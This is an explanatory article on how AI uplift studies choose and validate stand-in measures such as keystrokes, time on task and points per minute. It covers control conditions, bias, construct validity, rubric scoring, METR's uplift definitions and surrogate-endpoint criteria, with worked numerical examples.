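# Keystrokes, time on task and other stand-in measures in studies of AI uplift

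## What uplift studies measure, and what they count instead

An uplift study is an experiment that estimates how much access to an artificial intelligence (AI) system changes what people can do. The participants may be programmers fixing bugs, clinicians treating patients, or volunteers attempting laboratory work that resembles one step towards a biological weapon. Most of the systems in recent studies are large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants.

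The result that matters in an uplift study is often slow, expensive or dangerous to observe, so researchers record something easier to measure, such as keystrokes, minutes or lines of code. Readers can easily mistake these measures for findings about finished work.

### Uplift, and compared with what

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, define human uplift studies as those that measure how much AI access changes human performance on a task, compared with what would have happened without it. They call "uplift" a misnomer because some studies find that AI makes people slower or no better. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for such experiments, prefers "treatment effect", which implies no direction. It also notes that organisations use "uplift" loosely. The UK AI Safety Institute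 has used it for help to people who intend harm, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another rather than a change in human performance.

A study's control condition is the alternative it compares with AI access. Some studies give the control group internet search, while others provide a human expert or different software, and this choice can decide the result. An assistant that looks impressive compared with pen and paper may add little for someone who already has a good search engine, so a claim of uplift means almost nothing unless the study states its control condition.

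Most of these studies are randomised controlled trials (RCTs), in which chance decides who gets the AI. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) explains that random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference in outcomes to the intervention, since the groups should not differ systematically beforehand. Without random assignment, the cause of a difference can be unclear. In a 2019 study described on a University of Cambridge web page, more than 37,000 volunteers copied sentences on their own phones. Those who used predictive text averaged 33 words a minute, while those who typed without such aids averaged 35. But the volunteers chose for themselves whether to use it, and Li and Feit (2026) note in *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing* that fast typists in particular tend to ignore suggestions. The difference could therefore mean that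 predictive text slows people down or that slower typists use it more.

For any quantity Y that a trial records, the estimate of uplift is

uplift on Y = average Y with AI − average Y in the control condition.

The measured effect of AI depends on which outcome a study records. The target outcome is the result that someone's decision depends on, such as a working product or a correct answer. A surrogate, or stand-in measure, is what researchers record instead because it is cheaper, faster or safer to observe. The surrogate gap is the difference between AI's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the target outcome, with both on a common scale such as percentage change. Researchers cannot calculate this gap from a study that records only the surrogate.

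### From keystrokes to a better decision

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an independent researcher's paper on what it means for AI to save time, describes an office task. Working by hand, an analyst needs ninety minutes to write a one-page brief that takes its figures from the filings of three companies. If a manager will use the brief to choose between the companies, a study could count several things between the analyst's first key press and the manager's choice.

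| Stage | What a study could record | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|
| Typing | Keystrokes | Input |
| Working time | Minutes on the task | Input |
| Draft | Drafts or words produced | Activity |
| Accepted report | Reports per hour that pass a stated quality check | Throughput |
| Decision | Whether the manager chooses better | Consequence |

An input measure counts what goes into the work, an activity measure counts intermediate products, and throughput is the amount of finished work that meets a stated standard per unit of time. For the manager, the target outcome is in the last row. AI can change each of the earlier quantities without changing the next one.

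Saving keystrokes does not always save time. An assistant that writes the whole brief removes nearly all the typing, but the analyst still has to explain what she wants, wait, and read the result. The same problem occurs on a smaller scale with word suggestions on a phone. Li and Feit cite evidence that selecting a suggestion can take up to three times as long as an ordinary keystroke. At three times as long, a tap that fills in the last two letters of a word saves one key press but takes more time than typing both letters.

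Workers who save time do not necessarily do more work either. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers for the Bank of Korea in May and June 2025. Those who had used generative AI in the previous week reported that their working time fell by 3.8% on average. They also rated their current output on a scale where 100 was their output before AI. Across users, the correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, practically zero. Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly used the saved time for leisure on the job. That is plausible, but the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because both numbers are workers' own estimates and random error in either one pulls a correlation towards zero. A correlation across workers also doesn't rule out a rise in average output.

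Quality depends on the step from draft to acceptable report. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), people searched generative AI systems for faults and wrote up what they found. The median report was 52 words long with AI help that included a report generator, and 16 words without it. With that help, participants submitted 150 of 160 reports without editing the session's output. Reporting more than tripled by word count, but that count doesn't show whether the longer reports described the faults any better. One participant said of working with the AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

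In Lijo's example, one analyst checks the AI's draft against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. A second analyst reads the draft, likes it and hands it over uncorrected after six. The first has saved 62% of the ninety minutes the brief takes by hand, and the second has saved 93%. The second analyst produces ten drafts an hour, fifteen times the rate by hand. If only briefs with correct figures count, the first analyst produces about 1.8 an hour, compared with 0.67 by hand, and the second produces none.

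This is a thought experiment, but the pattern has appeared in a trial. Lijo cites work by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which management consultants attempted a task the researchers had picked because the model did it badly. Consultants with AI finished faster than those without it but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right.

Studies rarely count the time someone later spends dealing with wrong figures. *Queue & AI* (2026), a model of how work moves through an organisation, treats review and later correction as part of the time a task takes. On that definition, average time saved on first versions overstates the organisation's gain whenever AI shifts work to a later stage instead of removing it. Counting approvals can mislead too. Clear writing used to be a rough sign of careful work, but the paper points out that AI changes such signals and makes high-quality work harder to identify.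 The approvals a study counts may therefore be weaker evidence of quality than they were before AI.

Even a correct and accepted report may change nothing, because the manager has already decided or the figures don't bear on the choice. Medicine has better evidence on this last step than office work, because clinics record what happens to patients. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes a review of 1,469 records from 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, where an LLM advised clinicians inside the medical record system. The physicians on the panel judged that the advice matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, yet clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of encounters, though some of those notes were presumably right to begin with. The panel also found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters (7.8%), and 67 of these reached the final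 notes. Since the same panel made both judgments, some advice evidently matched the guidelines and was still unsafe.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* measured patient outcomes in a trial at 16 Kenyan facilities. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without LLM assistance and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the assisted group and 2.0% in the control group. After statistical adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with anything from a 45% cut in the odds of failure to an 8% rise. The trial showed how hard it is to establish a benefit in patient outcomes, not that the assistance was useless.

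### Why researchers count the early stages

The obvious reason to use stand-in measures is cost. Software logs keystrokes and timestamps automatically, but an expert has to read and score each finished report, preferably without knowing who had access to the AI.

Sample size pushes in the same direction. With n people in each of two groups and a standard deviation of σ between people, the uncertainty in the difference between the group averages is about σ√(2/n). Under the usual conventions, a trial can reliably detect an effect about 2.8 times that size. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with researchers had a median of 110 participants. With that many people split evenly, a study can detect an effect of roughly half a standard deviation. On a pass-or-fail task that half the control group completes, AI would have to raise the success rate from 50% to about 75% for the study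 to detect it reliably. If AI changes a measure by a large amount relative to the ordinary variation between people, 110 participants are enough for a clear result. Effects on rare outcomes are much harder to detect. The Kenyan trial had thousands of patients in each group, but treatment failed for only about two in a hundred.

Misuse research is harder still, because no ethical study can ask volunteers to build a weapon and count how many succeed. Researchers also can't recruit the attackers they worry about, so students or professionals take their place and perform a harmless task that shares some steps with the dangerous one. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends a laboratory protocol that fits an explicit risk model, a stated account of how the harm would come about. It also recommends measuring success at several points along the protocol,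 so that researchers can see where the AI helped. While a study of office work that measures only time could usually have measured more with more money, a study of weapons has to use a stand-in. Trusting that stand-in requires other evidence, including tests of whether it tracks the target outcome in settings where researchers can observe both.

### Noise, bias and the wrong quantity

People who distrust a measure often call it "unreliable" or "biased" when they mean something else. The confusion matters because each problem needs a different remedy.

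A noisy measure varies at random around the true value. For example, two graders may give the same brief a 6 and an 8 for reasons unrelated to AI. These errors average out over many briefs, so the noise makes the estimated difference between groups less precise but doesn't bias it. Adding participants or graders makes the estimate more precise.

A biased measure errs in a consistent direction. If graders know which briefs came from the AI group and mark them generously, a larger sample only makes the wrong answer more precise. The harm depends on whether the bias affects both groups equally. Suppose a timer starts five minutes late for everybody. Lijo's 90 minutes become 85, the careful analyst's 34 become 29, and the difference is still 56 minutes, although the percentage saved rises from 62 to 66. If the timer starts late only for the AI group, because the software begins logging at the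 first draft and misses the writing of the prompt, the measured saving is five minutes too large. Hiding the condition from graders removes the grading bias, and starting the timer when work begins removes the timing bias.

A measure can be free of both defects and still measure the wrong thing. The hasty analyst did take six minutes, and a perfect stopwatch in a perfectly randomised trial would confirm it. But time taken lacks construct validity as a measure of useful work. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is said to measure. *Principles and Guidelines* calls such a result "a credible answer to the wrong question". Neither randomisation nor a larger sample fixes this problem. Researchers have to record a different quantity, or show that the one they recorded moves with the target outcome.

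Questionnaires are prone to measuring the wrong thing because their questions sound interchangeable. *From Task Success to Productive Success* (2026) found that, with the quality of the result held fixed, most user ratings did not fall as working with the AI took more effort, and some rose. Two studies of the same system could therefore disagree because one asked about satisfaction and the other about speed, even if every participant answered honestly.

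### Who acts on the results

AI developers publish safety frameworks that commit them to stronger safeguards once a model passes certain capability thresholds. Uplift studies supply some of the evidence on whether a model has passed them. Governments are another audience for these studies. Paskov and colleagues point to the European Union's AI Act, which mandates evaluations of frontier models, and to New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53, which provide for public reporting of safety evaluations. These laws cover evaluation in general, of which uplift studies are one form. Employers want to know whether the software is worth its price and how many people they will need.

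Any of these measures can overstate or understate the risk. Volunteers with AI might write much better plans for a laboratory procedure and still fail at the bench, so a score for written plans would overstate the danger. Or a study might find no uplift on the one route to harm it tested, and officials might relax while another route remains open. *Principles and Guidelines* associates overestimates of AI with hasty deployment and over-reliance, and underestimates with complacency and too little investment in safety.

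The target outcome depends on who will use the study. Suh and Oh argue that standard productivity statistics may understate how AI benefits workers, because they do not record whether work has become easier. For a labour ministry concerned with working conditions, hours could be the target outcome and output a poor surrogate. The effect of a measurement error also depends on the user. If minutes saved overstate finished work, an employer can overpay for software, while a government monitoring whether AI is speeding up AI research can conclude that progress is faster than it is.

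## Choosing the outcome and scoring it

### Start with the decision

Designers of an uplift study should write down the decision it will inform before they choose a measure. A company deciding whether to buy an AI assistant for its analysts needs to know how many usable reports they would produce with it. A developer deciding whether to add safeguards to a model needs to know how likely a novice using it would be to complete a dangerous task. Minutes saved would be a poor measure for either decision.

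The decision also determines how large an effect must be to matter. If a licence costs £60 a month and an analyst's time costs £40 an hour, the licence pays for itself once it saves an hour and a half a month, about 1% of full-time hours, without lowering quality. If analysts' output has a standard deviation of 25%, a trial with 110 participants, the typical size, can reliably detect only effects of about 13% or more. Such a trial could show that the assistant is worth much more than it costs, but a result of "no significant effect" would not settle whether to buy it.

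*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers name one primary outcome before the trial, along with the smallest effect that would matter in practice. They may combine several outcomes into one score if they fix and justify the weights in advance. Without these commitments, a researcher can test many outcomes and report whichever looks best. If AI changes nothing and a study tests five unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one appears significant is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The guidelines propose a threshold of 0.5% for new claims about AI, which cuts that chance to about 2.5%. With the stricter threshold, researchers need about 70% more participants for an 80% chance of detecting a given effect.

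In a project led from the research organisation RAND, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies. One proposed several performance indicators for different dimensions of the work, and others favoured scoring sub-tasks. On a long task that nearly everyone fails, sub-task scores may be the only ones that can show a difference. This advice seems to conflict with the recommendation above, but researchers can follow both by using one outcome to test for an effect and the rest to explain it.

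Another interviewee suggested asking domain experts and decision-makers, before the study starts, how good a proxy the task is and what its results would mean in the real world. This takes little effort, and it's much harder to do honestly once everyone has seen the results. The same interviewee distinguished how well people use a model today from how well they will use it after a few years of practice. A decision to release a model depends on both, but a short trial with beginners measures only the first.

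Neither source settles how to choose an outcome. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 people to get 16 interviews, and only one interviewee worked at an AI company. Nobody has yet tested whether following the 33 guidelines makes studies better. But the guidelines include a useful template for reporting results, a sentence that names the population, the task, the kind of AI access, the outcome, the control condition and the period. Researchers can check that they have chosen an outcome by writing this sentence before the trial, with a blank for the effect. For example, they might write, "Among this firm's analysts, access to the assistant changed the number of accepted briefs per week by __, compared with internet search alone, over six weeks."

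### Time, quality, success or throughput

Researchers can express most performance outcomes as the time people need to reach a fixed quality, the quality they reach in a fixed time, the probability that they succeed, or throughput. The choice matters most when some people never finish the task.

A hypothetical trial has ten people in each group, a 60-minute limit and a clear test of whether the result works. In the control group, five people finish in 40 minutes each. In the AI group, eight finish, five in 30 minutes each and three in 55. Everyone else works until the limit and fails.

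| Summary of the same trial | Control | AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, finishers only | 40.0 min | 39.4 min | −2% |
| Average time, counting 60 minutes for non-finishers | 50.0 min | 43.5 min | −13% |
| Share who succeed | 50% | 80% | +30 points |
| Working results per hour | 0.60 | 1.10 | +84% |

The average time among finishers hides nearly all of the benefit. AI helped three slow people finish, and their times raise the AI group's average, while similar people in the control group didn't finish and so aren't counted. A study that reports "time to completion" but not what happened to non-finishers may therefore be comparing different kinds of people.

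Time to a fixed quality suits tasks with a clear end point that most people reach. The clock should stop when the work passes the test, not when the participant says it is done. When someone doesn't finish, researchers know only that their time exceeds the limit. Statisticians call such a time censored, and methods from medical survival studies can handle it. Counting it as exactly 60 minutes, as in the table, is simple but understates how long that person would have needed.

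Measuring the quality of work done in a fixed time gives every participant a score, including those who don't finish, and suits jobs with real deadlines. Because finishing early doesn't raise the score, participants gain nothing by trading quality for speed, but the measure also doesn't count the time saved when AI helps them finish early. A time limit that is too generous or too tight can hide a difference between the groups, because both may score at the top or bottom of the scale.

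The probability of success is a suitable outcome when a decision depends on whether people can do something at all, as in studies of misuse. People who don't finish count as failures, so the result still depends on the time limit. If the imaginary trial allowed 45 minutes instead of 60, five people would succeed in each group and uplift would be zero. If it allowed 35 minutes, five people would succeed in the AI group and none in the control group. A pass-or-fail measure also gives the same score to someone who nearly succeeded and someone who produced nothing, which is one reason practitioners want sub-task scores.

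Throughput suits repeated work such as handling claims. Researchers should divide the number of accepted results by total hours, including hours spent on failures. The 84% gain in the table holds only if anyone who finishes early starts another piece of work, which may be true in a claims office but isn't for a team that needs one report a week.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) used a throughput measure with a built-in quality standard. Security analysts at many companies check emails that employees have reported as possible phishing, attempts to trick the recipient into giving away passwords or money. Bono, who works at Microsoft, tested the company's own AI agent for this job. Analysts with the agent correctly identified up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails (true positives) per minute. A count of true positives doesn't include false alarms, so Bono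 also reported the accuracy of the analysts' verdicts, which improved by 77%.

Part of the speed gain came from how the agent ordered the queue. If analysts eventually read every email, putting likely phishing first helps them find it sooner but doesn't increase the total they find. Earlier detection is valuable in security, but a manager deciding how many analysts to hire can't assume that each one could handle 6.5 times as many emails a day.

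Participants who drop out pose a different problem from those who fail the task. If bored participants quit the control group, those who stay may be unusually able or determined. The guidelines recommend comparing everyone by the group they were assigned to, whatever tools they used, and watching for uneven dropout. Researchers can then adjust for non-compliance in a secondary analysis. If 80% of the AI group use the AI and 10% of the control group secretly use a chatbot, assignment changed whether about 70% of people used AI. A 14-point higher success rate in the AI group then implies a gain of 14 / 0.7 = 20 points for those people, provided assignment affected success only through AI use.

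### Scoring quality

Some tasks come with their own standard, such as a set of tests that code must pass. To score most writing and planning, researchers need a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. The guidelines advise researchers to fix the rubric before collecting data, apply it identically to both groups, and check it against expert judgment in a pilot.

A rubric that doesn't penalize errors gives long answers too much credit. Suppose participants list the risks in a contract and receive one point for each real risk. One participant lists five risks, all real, and scores 5. Another uses AI and lists twenty, of which six are real, and scores 6. If the rubric also deducts a point for each false risk, the scores become 5 and −8. The right penalty depends on how much trouble a false alarm causes the person who will use the list.

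*Principles and Guidelines* treats this as a failure of construct validity and distinguishes two forms. Construct-irrelevant variance arises when AI raises scores through something that isn't part of the skill, such as fluent or wordy prose. Construct underrepresentation arises when the outcome covers only the part of the work that AI makes easier. A legal drafting test scored on grammar and structure, with no check of the citations, would have both problems.

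The guidelines recommend removing identifying information from answers, shuffling them, and using graders with no other role in the study, so that graders don't know which group produced each answer. Graders may still be able to tell, because AI-written text often has a recognisable style. Researchers can test the blinding by asking graders to guess the group. If the two groups are the same size, guesses that are right about half the time suggest that the blinding worked. Blind grading can't remove the effect of participants' own expectations. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that people know whether they are using an AI, and that this can change how they behave.

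The people who receive the work may notice faults that an outside grader misses. Semafor's *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* cites a survey by the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab, in which 40% of 1,150 US workers said that in the previous month they had received low-quality AI-generated work that they or a colleague had to redo. These are self-reports, and the survey can't show how much bad work people would have produced without AI. A study could check for such faults by giving a sample of the finished work to someone who needs it and recording what that person has to fix.

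Researchers also have to show that graders agree. A common statistic is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means graders agree no more than they would by chance. The guidelines give 0.70 on a related reliability statistic as an example of a minimum.

Agreement matters more now that AI models do much of the grading. A model can score thousands of answers cheaply, while human experts score a subset to check it. A high alpha doesn't rule out bias. Humans and models may both overrate polished prose, and overall agreement can be high even when the model's errors are concentrated in one group. If the model marks answers 1.5 points too high in the AI group and 0.5 points too high in the control group, the measured uplift is one point too high. Researchers can use human scores from both groups to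 estimate that difference and subtract it, but those scores can't reveal an error that the human graders share.

### The trouble with points per minute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) faced most of these choices in a trial of ordinary workplace tasks, which it ran alongside a government unit on the future of work. According to the UK Government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026), the available evidence did not yet answer many of the questions that matter most for policy, and the unit exists partly to provide that evidence.

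AISI's *AI and the future of work* (2026) describes a pilot with 500 participants from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. AISI based the tasks on O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, which sorts general work activities into four categories. It chose the activity that appears in the most occupations in each category and wrote a task for it that needs no specialist knowledge. AISI randomly chose which participants could use a large language model released in early 2025. AI graders scored every answer against a rubric for the task, and humans also graded a subset of answers from both groups.

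| Task | Quality | Time | Points per minute | Agreement of human and AI graders (α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring processes | +22% | Not significant | Not significant | 0.822 |
| Specifying equipment | +23% | Not significant | Not significant | 0.919 |
| Organising and planning | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant | 0.693 |
| Interpreting information for others | Not significant | −42% | +102% | 0.841 |
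| All four tasks | +25% | Not significant | +61% | |

AISI suggests that AI didn't help with planning because the task called for open-ended strategic proposals, at which AI was weaker. That may be right, but the graders also agreed least on this task, and noisy scores make a real effect harder to detect. The trial therefore can't show whether AI failed to help or the scores were too noisy to reveal that it did. If each person did one task, there were about 60 people per group on each task, enough to detect only fairly large effects. AISI calls the results preliminary.

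The 61% gain in points per minute depends on a difference in time that was not statistically significant. Points per minute is quality divided by time, and AISI estimated its effects on a logarithmic scale, where division becomes subtraction. If all three averages come from the same answers, a 61% gain in points per minute and a 25% gain in quality imply that time fell by 1 − 1.25/1.61, or about 22%. On the logarithmic scale, that fall in time accounts for more than half of the gain in points per minute.

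The ratio also assumes, as AISI states openly, that every extra minute adds the same amount of quality, so a score of 10 in five minutes is as good as 20 in ten. On a task marked out of 20 with a pass mark of 14, a careful worker might score 18 in 30 minutes, or 0.6 points per minute, while a hasty worker scores 6 in five minutes, or 1.2 points per minute. By this measure the hasty worker is twice as productive, even though their answer is too poor to use. Someone who pastes the question into a chatbot and submits the reply after one minute, for 5 points, would have a higher ratio than either.

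In most work, the early points come quickly and the later ones require checking and revision, so the hasty worker probably couldn't keep up the same pace and reach 18 points after 15 minutes. The ratio is more defensible when each point represents a separate item of roughly equal value, such as a correctly sorted email.

A better summary uses the costs and benefits of the actual decision. If each point is worth £2 to an employer and each minute costs 50p, the careful answer is worth £36 − £15 = £21 and the hasty one £12 − £2.50 = £9.50. The hasty answer is worth more only if a minute costs more than 96p. An employer who needs a passing answer can instead count passes per hour, which is two for the careful worker and none for the hasty one. AISI reported quality, time and the ratio between them, so readers can apply their own weights, at least to the averages.

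Some researchers adjust scores for time taken, and the guidelines suggest reporting outcomes with and without this adjustment. The adjusted figure can mislead because AI affects how long people take. For example, among participants who spent 30 minutes, those with AI may be unusually diligent and those without it unusually quick. A fixed time limit avoids this problem.

Payment also affects the trade-off between speed and quality. A participant on a flat fee earns more per hour by rushing, so researchers who care about quality should pay for it. Paskov and colleagues note that stronger incentives make a study more like real work but also give people in the control group a reason to use AI secretly.

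### When AI changes which tasks people do

Trials usually give both groups the same task. In ordinary work, people with a new tool also change what they work on, and a single speed figure can't describe the benefit. In May 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, separated three measures:

- **Uplift on old tasks:** the hours that the pre-AI mix of tasks takes without AI, divided by the hours it takes with AI.
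- **Uplift on new tasks:** the hours that the post-AI mix would take without AI, divided by the hours it takes with AI.
- **Uplift in value:** the value of what people produce with AI, divided by the value of what they produced before, in the same working time.

METR's first example is a software engineer with an eight-hour day who writes documents and pull requests, which are bundles of code changes submitted for a colleague's approval. Each takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request and does nothing for documents. The engineer's value function is

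value = √(documents × pull requests),

so the engineer needs some of both. With this function, the best plan is always to spend half the day on each. Before AI, that yields four documents and four pull requests. With AI, it yields four documents and eight pull requests.

The old mix took eight hours without AI and now takes 4 + 2 = 6 hours with it, so uplift on old tasks is 8/6, or +33%. The new mix takes eight hours with AI and would have taken 4 + 8 = 12 without it, so uplift on new tasks is 12/8, or +50%. Value rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.66, a gain of 41%.

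In the second example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The engineer used to produce four documents and 0.8 of a pull request a day and now produces four of each. The time needed for the old mix falls from 8 hours to 4.8, a gain of 67%. The new mix takes 8 hours with AI and would have taken 24 without it, so uplift on new tasks is 200%. Value rises by 124%, from √3.2 ≈ 1.79 to 4.

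If time is split evenly and AI makes pull requests β times as fast, uplift on old tasks is the harmonic mean of 1 and β, uplift in value is the geometric mean, and uplift on new tasks is the arithmetic mean.

| Speed-up on pull requests | Old tasks: 2β/(1 + β) | Value: √β | New tasks: (1 + β)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | +33% | +41% | +50% |
| 5 times | +67% | +124% | +200% |
| 100 times | +98% | +900% | +4,950% |

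The last row, which extends METR's examples, shows how much the measures differ when AI makes one task take almost no time. Even with perfectly accurate timing, a study could claim that AI doubled this engineer's productivity or multiplied it by fifty, depending on the measure.

METR (2026) used the same kind of function to convert an eightfold increase in code output into the value of researchers' work. If coding took half of their time before AI, the value rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. The conversion treats the new code as equivalent to the old, but METR lists verbosity as one reason it might not be.

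#### Why value lies between the other two

In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove that uplift in value is at least as large as uplift on old tasks and no larger than uplift on new tasks. The proof assumes that people divide their time as well as possible and that doubling every output doubles their total value. It relies on the observation that the plan people choose must be at least as good as any other plan available to them.

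With AI, the engineer in the first example could keep the old mix and do 33% more of it, completing 5⅓ documents and 5⅓ pull requests. That work would take exactly eight hours and be worth 5.33. The engineer chose a different mix, so that mix must be worth at least as much. Uplift in value therefore can't be lower than uplift on old tasks.

The upper limit comes from how long the new mix would have taken before AI, which is 12 hours. Two-thirds of that mix, or 2⅔ documents and 5⅓ pull requests, would have fitted into the old working day and been worth about 3.77 units. The engineer could have produced that, but instead produced output worth 4 units. So the old output was worth at least two-thirds as much as the new output, and value can't have risen by more than 50%.

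Economists find the same result when they measure inflation. If they price last year's shopping basket at this year's prices, they ignore that people switch to whatever has become cheaper, and if they instead price this year's basket at last year's prices, they include things people would not have bought then.

The ordering fails if people misjudge where AI helps. Suppose AI halves the time for documents and leaves pull requests unchanged, but the engineer believes the reverse and moves two hours a day from documents to pull requests. Uplift on old tasks is 33%. The engineer now produces four documents and six pull requests, which would have taken ten hours without AI, so uplift on new tasks is 25%. Value rises by 22%, less than either. METR also warns that people may choose tasks to learn, and that there is no standard way to divide work into tasks.

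The assumption about doubling can fail as well. A firm that needs only four documents and four pull requests a day gains two spare hours from a faster assistant but no extra output, so whether value has risen depends on what those hours are worth. Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord criticised METR's assumptions about the value function. METR's economists acknowledged simplifying but replied that their main conclusion holds more broadly. *Formal Uplift* partly supports them with a version of the ordering that allows for diminishing returns, although that version compares absolute gains instead of ratios. Both versions can fail if people are mistaken about what AI is good at.

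#### Cadillac tasks

METR calls a task a "Cadillac task" if people do it only because AI has made it easy. One of the two economists who wrote *Formal Uplift* began building personal apps once an AI model could produce a working one in a single attempt. Earlier tools had reduced the effort, but not enough for him to bother.

Suppose an app used to take him 100 hours to build and now takes one, and he builds five. Counting them as new tasks gives a saving of 495 hours. But if he didn't think an app was worth four hours of his time, the five together can't be worth more than 20 hours to him. He spent five hours on them, so his gain is at most 15 hours.

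In *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, Cunningham (2026) gives a similar example from his own work. If he spends five minutes a day on literature reviews that would have taken eight hours without AI, he appears to do 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day. He doubts that his real productivity has doubled, because without AI he wouldn't have done most of the tasks it speeds up.

Cunningham and Whitfill suspect that Cadillac tasks are common and help explain why workers report huge gains while national productivity grows modestly. Their explanation is plausible, but they don't estimate how much time people spend on these tasks. Faulty self-reports and slow adoption could produce the same pattern.

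#### Choosing the task list

How researchers pick tasks determines which kind of uplift they measure. If they draw tasks from last year's records, they estimate uplift on old tasks, but the estimate moves towards uplift on new tasks if people choose their tasks expecting to use AI. METR thinks its trials with software developers fall in between.

The same problem arises when researchers combine a speed-up with the share of working time it affects. Cunningham's formula for the effect on total output is

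output with AI / output without AI = [(1 − s) + s × β^(ε − 1)]^(1/(ε − 1)).

Here s is the share of time that the affected tasks took before AI, β is the speed-up, and ε measures how easily one kind of task substitutes for another. With a fivefold speed-up, a share of 10% and ε = 2, which means people readily switch to the faster tasks, output rises by 40%. If the 10% instead comes from a survey taken after people adopted AI, the share before AI was about 2%, and output rises by 8.7%. A study that reports a time share without a date can therefore be wrong about the gain in output by a factor of more than four.

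Researchers can also ask about value directly. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast, while the medians on three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. For one of these, respondents estimated how many months the previous month's work would have taken without AI, if it had to be equally valuable. For another, they estimated how many copies of themselves, all without AI, the team would have to hire to replace them.

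People may be switching to tasks that are quick with AI but less important, which could explain the gap between speed and value. The data don't prove this, because all the figures are self-reports from a convenience sample, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. Two of the value questions also should have produced nearly the same answer but didn't. METR examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could inspect public work from only two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

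Cunningham suggests an experiment that relies less on opinion. Researchers could add a delay to each task, such as several minutes of solving CAPTCHAs, and see which tasks people abandon. If someone drops an AI-assisted task when it takes five extra minutes, the task can't be worth much more to them than the time it took before the delay was added, even if it would have taken hours without AI.

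## Testing whether one measure can stand in for another

A famous failure in medicine shows why stand-in measures need testing. Heart attack survivors who have irregular extra heartbeats die more often than those who don't. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* recounts that a drug that reduced irregular heartbeats won approval partly because of that association. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether such drugs saved lives. It compared drug with placebo only in patients whose irregular beats a drug had already suppressed, so everyone in the comparison had responded well on the stand-in measure. NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, reports that over an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients taking flecainide or encainide, two of the drugs tested, died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%).

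Irregular heartbeats predicted death, but that didn't show how these drugs would affect the death rate. Similarly, even if the fastest analysts in an office are also the most accurate, software that makes everyone faster may make everyone less accurate.

### Prentice's criteria

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict definition. A measure counts as a surrogate only if a test of whether treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether treatment affects the true outcome. For an uplift study, let Z be AI access (1 with it, 0 without), S the surrogate and Y the target outcome. Researchers usually turn the definition into four conditions:

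- AI changes the target outcome: P(Y | Z) ≠ P(Y).
- AI changes the surrogate: P(S | Z) ≠ P(S).
- The surrogate predicts the target outcome: P(Y | S) ≠ P(Y).
- Among people with the same value of the surrogate, AI access makes no further difference: P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S).

Statisticians call the last condition surrogacy, and it is by far the hardest to meet. If the surrogate is time spent on a brief, it requires that people who take, say, 40 minutes are right equally often with and without AI.

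A trial can show that one measure is not a valid surrogate for another, but it can't prove that it is. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of a multiple sclerosis drug, treats the condition for surrogacy as met if the drug's effect is no longer statistically significant after adjustment for the surrogate. A surrogate passes that test more easily in a small trial than in a large one, because small trials produce fewer significant results. Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) add that the criteria for surrogacy are hard to verify and match Prentice's definition only when both outcomes are yes-or-no.

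Even when a study assigns AI at random, comparing people who took the same time can mislead, because the study doesn't assign how long each person takes. Skill makes people both faster and more accurate. If AI speeds up the work, those who take 40 minutes with it may be less skilled than those who take 40 minutes without it. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* makes the general point that comparing people who happen to share a surrogate value differs from setting that value by experiment.

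### The proportion explained

Few surrogates account for the whole of a treatment's effect, so in 1992 Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin proposed to measure how much of it they do account for. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the validation of surrogate endpoints in randomized experiments*, extended the proposal to more kinds of outcome. The usual formula is

proportion explained = 1 − (effect of AI on Y among people with the same S) / (total effect of AI on Y).

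If AI raises accuracy by 10 points overall, and by 4 points among people who take the same time, then time explains 60% of the effect.

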